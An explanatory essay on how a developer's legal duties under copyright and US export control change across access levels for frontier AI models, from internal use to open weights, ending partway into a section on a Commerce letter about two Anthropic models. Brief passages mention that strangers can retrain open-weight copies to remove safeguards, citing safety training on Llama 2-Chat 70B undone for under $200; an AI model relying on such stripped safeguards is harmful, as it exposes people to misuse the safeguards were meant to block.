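# Whether restricting who can access an AI model changes what its developer owes

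## What access levels are and what a developer can owe

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer can keep such a model for its own staff, let outside researchers study it, give it to a few chosen companies, sell it to the public as an online service, or publish it for anyone to download. Each of these is an access level, a term that covers both who can use a model and the form in which they get it.

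Developers often justify a narrow access level on safety grounds, since a model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team will also find them for a thief. But the choice of access level also affects what the developer owes under the law. Some legal duties begin only when a model reaches someone outside the company, so a developer that never gives outsiders access may never have those duties. Others apply from the first day of training. The two questions are whether restricting access reduces what a developer owes and whether it should.

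Restricting access to a model does not change what the model can do. A model with expert knowledge of viruses has that knowledge whether ten people or ten million use it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) criticize arguments about open and closed AI for confusing how capable a system may become with who may obtain that capability.

### The five levels

| Access level | Who can use the model | What the developer can still see | Can the developer withdraw access? |
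|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Whatever it chooses to log | Yes |
| Research access | Outsiders who study or evaluate the model | Their requests, if the model stays on computers the developer controls | Yes, unless they hold a copy |
| Partner access | Selected organisations, for their own work | The same, within the limits of the contract | Yes, unless they hold a copy |
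| Public hosted access | Anyone who opens an account | Accounts and requests | Yes, for one user or for all |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Almost nothing | No |

Internal use involves the fewest people, but they can often do the most with the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, once the system is doing real work rather than still being developed. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change experimental code or start training other models, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. Only the developer can observe internal use, because it leaves no traces that a regulator could pick up, such as the user complaints, press coverage and independent research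 that follow public use.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of research access: black-box (sending requests and reading the answers), grey-box (a limited view of the model's internal workings) and white-box (a full view, plus the ability to train the model further). Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

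Academics who want to use a model for their own research can get access through separate programmes that offer free accounts or credits. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten such programmes. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not state how long access would last. Between five and seven, depending on how one reads the terms, did not state who was accountable for the use, so a researcher could be admitted without knowing who would pay if something went wrong.

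Partner access is for organisations that want to use the model in their work, before a public release or instead of one. For example, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that roughly 50 partners had Claude Mythos Preview. Partners are usually under contract, and the contract can determine how much of their use the developer sees. Anthropic's page for a later model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, sets a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring, but exempts some customers who already had an agreement that nothing would be kept. The same page says that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic built for broader release, are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. The same weights can therefore be offered at two access levels at once, so it may make no sense to ask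 what the developer owes for "the model" without specifying the version.

With public hosted access, anyone can use the model but nobody can download it. It runs on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. According to Toh and Jain, a host can monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off a user, investigate abuse, repair the safeguards, and shut the model down. A shutdown can happen fast. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 to suspend all use of two models by foreign nationals. In response, it disabled both models for every customer. By the next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that both were off.

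A developer loses these controls when it releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who downloads them has the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A stranger can retrain the copy, remove its safeguards and pass it on without the developer knowing. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A licence can forbid certain uses but can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

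*Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, meaning whether a developer makes something available, from access, meaning whether people have the resources and skill to use it. For example, a developer may release a very large model, but few people own the hardware to run it.

Özcan and colleagues propose one intermediate arrangement, in which only credentialed researchers can download a model, as with biomedical databases. Its weakness is that a recipient can share the file. A developer can cut off any of a million accounts on its own service, but it can't remove copies from the computers of 20 laboratories. Its control over a model therefore probably depends more on the form of access than on the number of users.

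### Staged release and where these ideas came from

Staged release means widening access from one level to the next, with a decision at each step. The developer can stop at any level.

The best-known early case of a developer holding back a model is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, out of concern that people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It instead released a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by a larger one in May and a third, with 774 million parameters, in August. OpenAI spaced out the releases to give people time to study each version and debate its effects.

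Meanwhile OpenAI shared the unreleased model with selected outsiders, including four research organisations it named in August. One of them was studying how terrorists might use the model. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the weights could only delay wider access to such a model. In November OpenAI published the full weights, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

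Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academics in the field as reacting largely negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2; some suspected a bid for publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without a rigorous assessment, and that withholding the model kept independent researchers from checking its claims. In effect, EFF was saying that a developer that restricts access owes the public a better explanation of why.

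OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size, and each version, once published, was permanently available to everyone. For that reason, Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, did not count it as an example of structured access, which means letting people use a model at arm's length, under controls on what they do with it and controls that stop them from altering or rebuilding it. Shevlane's argument rests on the fact that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy, and a tool. A developer that shares the file must share either too little for the model to work or enough for people to use it however they like. Microsoft researchers faced this choice with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text unless they found substitute code online,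 which gave them the full working model. Running the model in the cloud avoids the dilemma, because users get the tool without the file. OpenAI did this with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, then set out a scale of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based (through an interface that other programs can call), downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes a model easier for outsiders to audit and leaves power less concentrated in a few firms, but it also makes risks harder for the developer to control. Solaiman treats staged release as a single level, though for legal purposes it works better as a series of steps, since a new duty can begin at any of them. Solaiman also describes a staged release that failed. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish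 the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Five things a developer can owe

"Responsibility" covers several obligations, and a developer may have some without the others. A developer may owe care in building and testing a model, which includes choosing the training data sensibly, looking for dangerous abilities, adding safeguards and fixing what fails. Much of this work happens before any outsider has access.

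Security of the weights means protecting them from theft and leaks. This obligation matters most while few people have the model, because a thief then has something to gain. It has almost no purpose once the developer has published the weights.

Public disclosure means telling people what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. Reports to government can contain much of the same information, but they need not be public, and a company may reasonably include details it would keep from competitors and attackers. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose four kinds of information about models in internal use (capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance). They intend the list for both public disclosure and reports to government.

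Compensation for harm means paying the people whom the model has injured, so a careless developer may pay nothing if nobody was hurt. Some rules do not require proof of carelessness, so even a careful developer may have to pay when someone is injured.

Every legal duty also has a trigger, the event that starts it. A kettle factory's duty not to steal copper applies before it has made any kettles, but its duty to provide a buyer with a working kettle begins only when it sells one. With AI models, the usual triggers are copying, possession, supply and harm. Kwon and Casper trace the weak coverage of internal use to habits of thought from product regulation, in which a company finishes developing a product, then puts it on the market, and the risks come from customers using it. A law built on that sequence can fail to cover a model used only inside the company, depending on how the law defines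 words such as "deploy".

Whether restricting access changes what a developer owes depends on what triggers each legal duty. If the trigger is giving someone the model, restricting access can postpone or avoid the duty. But if the trigger is copying a book or possessing something dangerous, the developer may already have triggered the duty, and restricting access will not undo that.

What the law requires is a separate question from what it ought to require. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but such a framework may be only a promise. Statutes in California and New York, for example, provide for confidential summaries to government of the risks from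 internal use. The four categories from Charnock, Moreno and colleagues are a proposal for what such reports should contain, so a developer does not break the law merely by leaving one out. But a gap in a statute does not show that the developer was right to do nothing.

### An invented model

It helps to follow one model through all five levels. Call it Larch. An American company trained Larch on copied books. Larch can find flaws in software that human experts have missed, and it gives expert help in virology, the study of viruses. Some of the company's engineers are foreign nationals, and some of Larch's later users are in the European Union. The company widens access in this order:

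1. Its own engineers use Larch to write code and run tests.
2. Twenty outside research groups get access so that they can study it.
3. Fifty companies use it to search their own software for flaws.
4. The company opens Larch to the public as a hosted service.
5. It publishes the weights.

Until the last step, Larch runs only on computers the company controls, and nobody outside the company has a copy. Its abilities stay the same throughout, apart from any safeguards the company adds or a user removes. The steps change who can reach those abilities, and so which triggers the company has set off. The company set off one trigger before the first step, by copying the books when nobody, not even its own engineers, could yet ask Larch a question.

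## Copyright: copying for training and making a model available

To train a language model on a book, a developer has to copy the book. The developer downloads or scans the text, cleans it, stores it, and copies pieces into memory during training. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to make copies under both American and European law, so the developer needs permission or an exception, whoever later gets to use the model. This right, called the reproduction right, is broad. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the EU's 2001 copyright directive, under which the right covers copies that are "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent". An Advocate General advises the EU's Court of Justice, and the opinion concerns the first case about generative AI to reach that court.

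Giving people access to a work is a separate act from copying it. American law has separate rights to distribute copies to the public and to perform or display a work publicly. In the EU, the right of communication to the public includes making a work available for people to access when and where they choose. A developer may therefore infringe once by copying a song for training and again when its chatbot shows the lyrics to a user. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) makes a similar distinction between training, which may be reproduction, and output that reaches people through a public interface, which may be communication to the public.

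Restricting access to a model can't undo the copying done to train it, but it may affect whether that copying was lawful. This is because fair use, the main American defence, depends partly on the purpose of the copying and whom it harmed.

### Fair use

That defence is fair use, which excuses some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

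1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copied work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The second factor concerns only the work itself (a novel gets stronger protection than a technical manual). Access can come into the other three.

Under the first factor, courts look more favourably on research than on commercial use. Judges also give much weight to whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. But a company's copying doesn't become noncommercial just because the company keeps the results internal. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles for their own research files. A federal appeals court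 in New York held that this was not fair use, partly because publishers had a working system for selling licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, cites the case in a brief supporting authors and publishers against OpenAI.

The third factor is more favourable to a developer that limits what people can see. Google scanned whole books for its search service but showed searchers only snippets, and in Authors Guild v. Google (2015) the same New York court gave more weight to how much text the public could read than to how much Google had copied. A developer has a similar argument if its filters stop a model from reproducing books, or if it has no outside users.

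Access probably matters most under the fourth fair use factor, though how much depends on which harm the judge counts. If the harm is that a model writes books that compete with the authors' own, a model that only its developer's engineers can use will do little of that, unless the developer sells what it writes. Keeping the model private doesn't undo the harm if what the authors lost is a licence fee, because they lose it when the company copies the book. Since the Supreme Court's decision in Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), judges have also considered what would happen if everyone behaved as the defendant did, so a company can't rely on its own project being small.

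### Ross, Anthropic and Meta in court

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a search tool for lawyers on material taken from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. The material included headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law by Westlaw's editors. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) describes how lawyers typed in questions and got back relevant passages from court opinions. The tool didn't give them the headnotes, but the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, still ruled in February 2025 that the copying was not fair use. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* identifies the ruling as the first American decision on fair use and AI training data.

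The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed that ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The appeal concerned a partial judgment, so it did not end the case.

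The decision's reach is uncertain. The court stressed that it was not ruling on generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expect the parties in pending AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied "merger", the rule that nobody can own a form of words when there are very few ways to express the idea.

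In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued over the books Anthropic copied while developing Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites, and later bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. He noted that the authors had not accused Claude of giving infringing copies to users, which suggests that a complaint about output might have gone differently. He also rejected the idea that an impressive product excuses every unseen step in making it.

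In July 2026, the judge who took over the case gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement over the piracy, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors and publishers had by then claimed about 91% of the books. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reported that the judge rejected objections that the payout was too small. The payment is based on the number of books, regardless of how many people use Claude. A company that had pirated the same library and never released a model could have faced much the same claim. The settlement also makes it unlikely that an appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning on training.

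Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided Kadrey v. Meta. Thirteen authors had sued over Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta publishes, and Meta too had taken books from pirate sites. Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on harm to the market. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that Meta won on a record with no evidence of such harm. Chhabria treated Meta's use as commercial even though anyone can download Llama for free, because Meta expected to earn money from its AI. The ruling left open a separate claim about distribution. Meta had used file-sharing software that can upload pieces of a file to strangers while it downloads the rest, so it may have distributed books to the public before training anything on them.

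Kadrey is ongoing. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that in June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already disagreed on a new question. In New York, OpenAI has asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule in its favour without a trial in a large group of copyright cases. In a brief opposing this request, the Copyright Alliance argues that training is not transformative, that a healthy market in training licences already exists, and that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against a developer.

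How widely the developers shared their models doesn't explain who won these cases. Meta released its model to the public and won on training. Ross lost, although it sold a narrow tool that never displayed the material it had copied. The judges disagreed about harm. Bibas counted damage to a potential market for AI training data. Chhabria thought that argument was circular, because every defendant in a fair use case has failed to pay for a licence, but he worried a great deal that models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup was persuaded by neither argument, and compared the second to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing writers. If Chhabria is right, a developer that keeps its model in-house has a much better defence than one that sells it, but if Bibas is right, the harm occurs before anyone has access to the model.

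The US Copyright Office has come closest to making access part of the test. In May 2025 it issued a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, the third part of its series *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The Office considers training most transformative when the developer means to use the model for research, or in a closed system limited to a task that doesn't replace the original works. "Closed" here has more to do with what a model does than with how many people use it, so a model that writes thrillers would be a bad candidate even if only 50 publishers could use it. The Office thought fair use unlikely for a developer that makes commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing content, especially if it got them through illegal access. It also accepted that both lost licence fees and a flood of competing works can count as harm. Courts don't have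 to follow the Office.

So far the rulings may have changed how companies get books more than who they let use their models. *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (Entangled Text, December 2026) reports that, according to authors suing Meta, an internal slide deck called pirated book collections "Unsafe" and cited the Anthropic ruling as the reason for Project Vellum, a programme to buy and scan printed books. Meta is fighting to keep its lawyers' reasoning sealed.

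### The European mining exceptions

European copyright law has a list of specific exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. The EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can rely on it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries | Anyone, including companies |
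| Permitted purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access to the works | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Can the copyright owner opt out? | No | Yes, by expressly reserving the right |
| How long copies may be kept | As long as the research needs them, including to check results, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them |

Most AI companies have to rely on Article 4. In the case before the Court of Justice, the Hungarian publisher Like Company says that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's news articles. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, the publisher argues that the exception can't apply because the training caused economic harm and was not for legitimate scientific research. The research argument looks weak because only Article 3 requires a research purpose.

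Advocate General Szpunar disagreed with the publisher too. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarizes his advice of 3 November 2026 that the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. He advised the judges not to answer the training questions, which he regarded as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The advice doesn't bind the court, which has not yet ruled.

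*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits in the opinion. First, a developer may not take works from plainly illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical locks. Second, it must respect opt-outs. For online content, these must be machine-readable. A robots.txt file (a website's instructions to automated visitors) is enough, and a sentence in the site's terms of use might be too, if current web crawlers can reliably interpret it. Neither limit depends on who later uses the model, so a company that keeps its model internal must respect the same opt-outs as one that releases it to the public.

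Access becomes relevant when a model answers users' questions. Gemini can fetch news articles from the web while it responds. In Szpunar's view, Google may repeat the facts in an article but can infringe the publisher's rights if an answer recognisably reuses the wording, to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. The separate right of making available applies when this happens systematically. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Most of this would be hard to apply to a model with no outside users.

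### Whether a trained model contains copies

If some of the numbers in a model's weights amount to a stored copy of a song, the developer keeps copying the song for as long as it keeps the model, and giving someone the weights also gives them the song. Otherwise, copyright hardly applies to the weights once training ends. Within a week in November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave what looked like opposite answers on whether weights can contain such a copy.

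Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, the image generator whose weights leaked ahead of their planned release. During the trial, Getty dropped its main complaint about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped the complaint about output after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. That left a claim that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but she found that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store Getty's photographs and never had. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

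GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT return large parts of them. The Munich Regional Court concluded that the models' parameters contained the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction, even though no one could locate a specific line in the parameters. The exception for text and data mining did not cover this, because storing a whole lyric goes beyond analysing it. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output. The judgment was not final, and OpenAI said it disagreed with it.

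The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Munich case involved a model that reproduced the works at issue, while everyone in the London case agreed that the model did not store them. The courts also applied different statutes. Both decisions are compatible with the view that a model contains copies only of what it has memorised, in which case whether it contains a copy would depend on the model and the work. In Kadrey, Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books, even when Meta's expert tried to make it reproduce them.

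The Court of Justice may not decide whether a model can itself be a copy. Verfassungsblog (2025) described it as reasonable to argue that it can, but predicted that the judges would probably be able to avoid the question. They could do so by following Szpunar's advice to reject the training questions.

If European courts followed the Munich ruling, developers would have more reason to restrict access. A company that publishes weights would be distributing whatever the model had memorised, while one that runs the model on servers abroad and filters the answers would hand over much less. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* similarly warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which multinationals offer AI as a service, without solving the problem of consent or payment for creators.

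### Training as research, then selling

To exploit rules that favour research, a company could have a friendly university collect the data, or describe its own training run as research, and sell the model later.

To count as a research organisation under the EU's 2019 directive, a body must have research, or research and teaching, as its main goal. It must also either work not for profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A body fails the test if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. An AI company's own laboratory would therefore struggle to qualify, however few people can access its models. The directive's preamble says that research organisations, including universities, can still rely on the exception when they work with industry in public-private partnerships.

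German courts have ruled on one such arrangement. LAION, a nonprofit association, built a free dataset of nearly six billion links to images with descriptions, which companies used to train commercial image generators. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had copied one of his pictures while building the dataset. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim under the research exception and, as the law firm Revera notes, left open whether the commercial exception applied. The court found it sufficient that LAION gave the dataset away for research, and did not think later commercial use by others changed the purpose of LAION's own copying. A higher court in Hamburg upheld the dismissal in December 2025.

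That ruling protects only LAION. A company that downloads the pictures makes its own copies and needs its own exception, normally Article 4 with its opt-outs. There is a larger gap when the research body trains the model itself and passes the finished weights to a company. If the weights contain no copies, as in the Getty case, the company has copied nothing and may owe the artists nothing. If they contain memorised works, as in the GEMA case, Article 3 wouldn't cover passing them on, because for ordinary copyright works it is an exception only to the reproduction right. No court in these cases has ruled on such a transfer.

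American judges can deal with the problem more directly, because fair use depends on what a defendant was really doing. Alsup wrote in Bartz that someone who copies a textbook from a pirate site has already infringed, even with research in mind. Texaco's scientists were doing research, and the company still lost. The law is less clear about a company that trained a model for research in good faith and decided two years later to sell it. The copying was finished by then, and the three AI rulings don't settle whether a later sale can make it unfair. The company's planning documents would probably matter a lot.

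### Disclosures that begin when a model is available

Authors can enforce these rights only if they can find out what a developer copied. Two laws now require developers to publish information about training data, and both apply when a developer makes a model available, not when it copies works.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including how they find and respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a European Commission template that covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, among other things. Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers that publish weights under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's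 documentation requirements, but not from these two duties. The Act does not apply to models made solely for scientific research.

The preamble to the Act adds that a developer needs the copyright policy regardless of where it trained the model. Copyright is territorial, so American law applies when an American company copies books in Iowa. But the company still needs a policy on European opt-outs if it brings the model to the EU market. The legislators didn't want a developer to gain a competitive advantage in Europe by training under weaker rules elsewhere.

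California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, instead applies when a developer makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, whether or not it charges them. The developer must first post documentation about its training data. The documentation covers the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they include copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. It can be a high-level summary, so an author may learn that a company used copyrighted books without learning which ones.

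The European and Californian laws may treat partner access differently. A developer that sells a model to a dozen European banks has probably placed it on the market, and would then have to publish a summary of the training data even though the public can't use the model. A similar deal with a dozen Californian banks may not make the system "publicly available". Neither law applies to a model that only its developer's American staff can use.

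This makes copying for a private model hard to detect. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar refers publishers who wonder whether a developer respected their opt-outs to the summary of training content required by the AI Act. A developer that doesn't place its model on the market has the same duty under the reproduction right, where that right applies, but doesn't have to publish the summary. Outsiders also can't prompt the model for evidence that it was trained on their books. They would have to learn about the copying from a leak, a whistleblower or a lawsuit about something else.

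### Larch and the copied books

Larch's developer copied the training books in the United States, so whether the copying was lawful depends on fair use. If the company bought the books and scanned them, Alsup's reasoning supports a finding of fair use. If it took them from a pirate site, it may have infringed copyright as soon as it downloaded them. In most cases, a US court can award at least $750 for each infringed work if the owner registered the copyright in time. For 100,000 such books, that would be at least $75 million, even if the company had deleted Larch before its own engineers could use it.

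As long as only those engineers use Larch, to write code and run tests, the company can argue that Larch takes no sales from novelists. If a judge counts lost licence fees as harm to the novelists, the company has no good defence on that point. During that time, EU and California law don't require the company to publish anything about its training data.

Opening Larch to 20 research groups probably changes little, because its developer copied the books to build a commercial product and can't rely on the groups' research purpose to justify that copying. When the 50 companies start using Larch, their location matters, because one paying customer in the EU is probably enough to require the copyright policy and the public summary.

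California's law also applies once the company offers public hosted access. Any author can then prompt Larch for the first chapter of their book. If Larch reproduces it, the output creates a new copyright problem for the company, which it can reduce with filters. Once the company publishes the weights, it can no longer rely on those filters, and a court that followed the Munich ruling would treat it as distributing every passage Larch had memorised.

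## Export control: who may be given a model

Export controls limit what a country's companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. A developer's duties under export law begin when something reaches a foreign person, who may be an engineer in its own office, whereas its duties under copyright law begin when it copies a book. Export duties depend on who a model's users are, where they are, and whether they get the model itself or only its answers. The number of users hardly matters.

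The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main American rules for civilian technology with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An item can be subject to these rules without needing a licence. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, and whether an exporter needs a licence to send one depends mostly on the destination country. Exporters can usually send unlisted items without a licence, except to embargoed countries or blacklisted buyers, or for forbidden uses such as missile programmes.

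### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to goods, software and "technology", which they define as "information necessary" for developing or using other items that the rules cover (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Both a blueprint for a sensitive machine tool and an engineer's explanation of how to build one count as technology.

Sending an item out of the United States, by ship or by email, is an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Such a release is called a deemed export, and it is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa is therefore a foreign person,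 but one with a green card isn't.

A release happens when a foreign person learns the technology. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, this can happen through an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or through a spoken or written exchange. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release.

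Software exists as source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, which computers run and people can barely read. Of the two, only source code can be the subject of a deemed export. A shop in Boston can sell a French student a disc of object code without exporting anything, but mailing that disc to Paris would be an export.

Rozenshtein regards model weights as technology, although they look a lot like object code because they are billions of numbers that only a computer can interpret. According to the Harvard essay, access to the weights is probably a release. On that view, a foreign engineer who works directly with a model's weights receives a deemed export, even if the model never leaves the building. Internal use, the narrowest access level, can therefore trigger export controls.

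Customers of a cloud service use software on someone else's computer and never receive its code. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS said that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Ordinary online software has mostly been treated the same way.

According to BIS, a company that would need permission to transfer a technology needs comparable permission to hand over a key or password that it knows will release that technology. A login that opens the weights file is very different from one that opens a chat window. This may matter for safety research. An outside evaluator with black-box access resembles a cloud customer, but one with white-box access, who can examine the weights, resembles someone receiving the technology. Giving a foreign evaluator white-box access could therefore create an export problem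 that giving millions of foreign users a chatbot does not.

| What a foreign person receives | If the person is abroad | If the person is in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Export | Deemed export |
| Object code | Export | Not an export |
| Unpublished weights | Export | Deemed export, if weights are technology |
| Answers from a hosted model | Disputed | Disputed |
| Published weights | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |

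In this table, "export" means only that export control rules apply. Whether the developer needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the use.

### Publishing a model and sharing it privately

Published weights fall outside the rules because section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published technology and software, apart from a few categories such as some encryption programs. Publishing means making something available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website.

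Section 734.8 has a related exclusion for fundamental research. It applies to research in science, engineering or mathematics when the researchers intend to publish the results and have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions on publication. A professor can discuss such work with foreign students without asking BIS. The exclusion is little help to a developer that keeps its weights secret, since it doesn't intend to publish them. Outside academics with research access can rely on it for their own findings, but they may lose it if their contract lets the developer veto the paper. They usually keep it if the contract only allows a short review to remove trade secrets.

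These exclusions protect the open exchange of ideas, but they have the odd result that an AI developer can leave the rules by giving up all control of its weights. If a developer sends its weights to one careful laboratory in Toronto, under a contract that forbids the laboratory to share them, that is an export. If it instead posts the weights for anyone to download, including the Chinese military, they are no longer subject to the EAR.

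There are decent reasons for this. A licence requirement can't achieve much once everyone has the file, and requiring permission to publish may violate the First Amendment. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a federal appeals court panel held, by two votes to one, that licensing the publication of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. Still, the futility of controlling a model after publication is not a reason against controlling it before publication.

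The Biden administration built the same asymmetry into its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule mainly covered exports of advanced chips, but it also put model weights on the BIS list for the first time. Entry 4E091 covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allies and partners. Open weights were exempt at any size. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that they were exempt because nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, so each stronger open release would have freed some closed models from control.

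The entry never had much effect. In May 2025, before developers had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the administration had promised a replacement but its form and timing were unclear. Thirteen months later, Reddie described 4E091 as an entry BIS was not enforcing. Commerce therefore had no working general rule on model weights when it decided in June 2026 to stop foreigners from using two models.

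### Commerce's letter about Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model at two access levels. Fable was public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while a few partners had access to Mythos for defensive security work.

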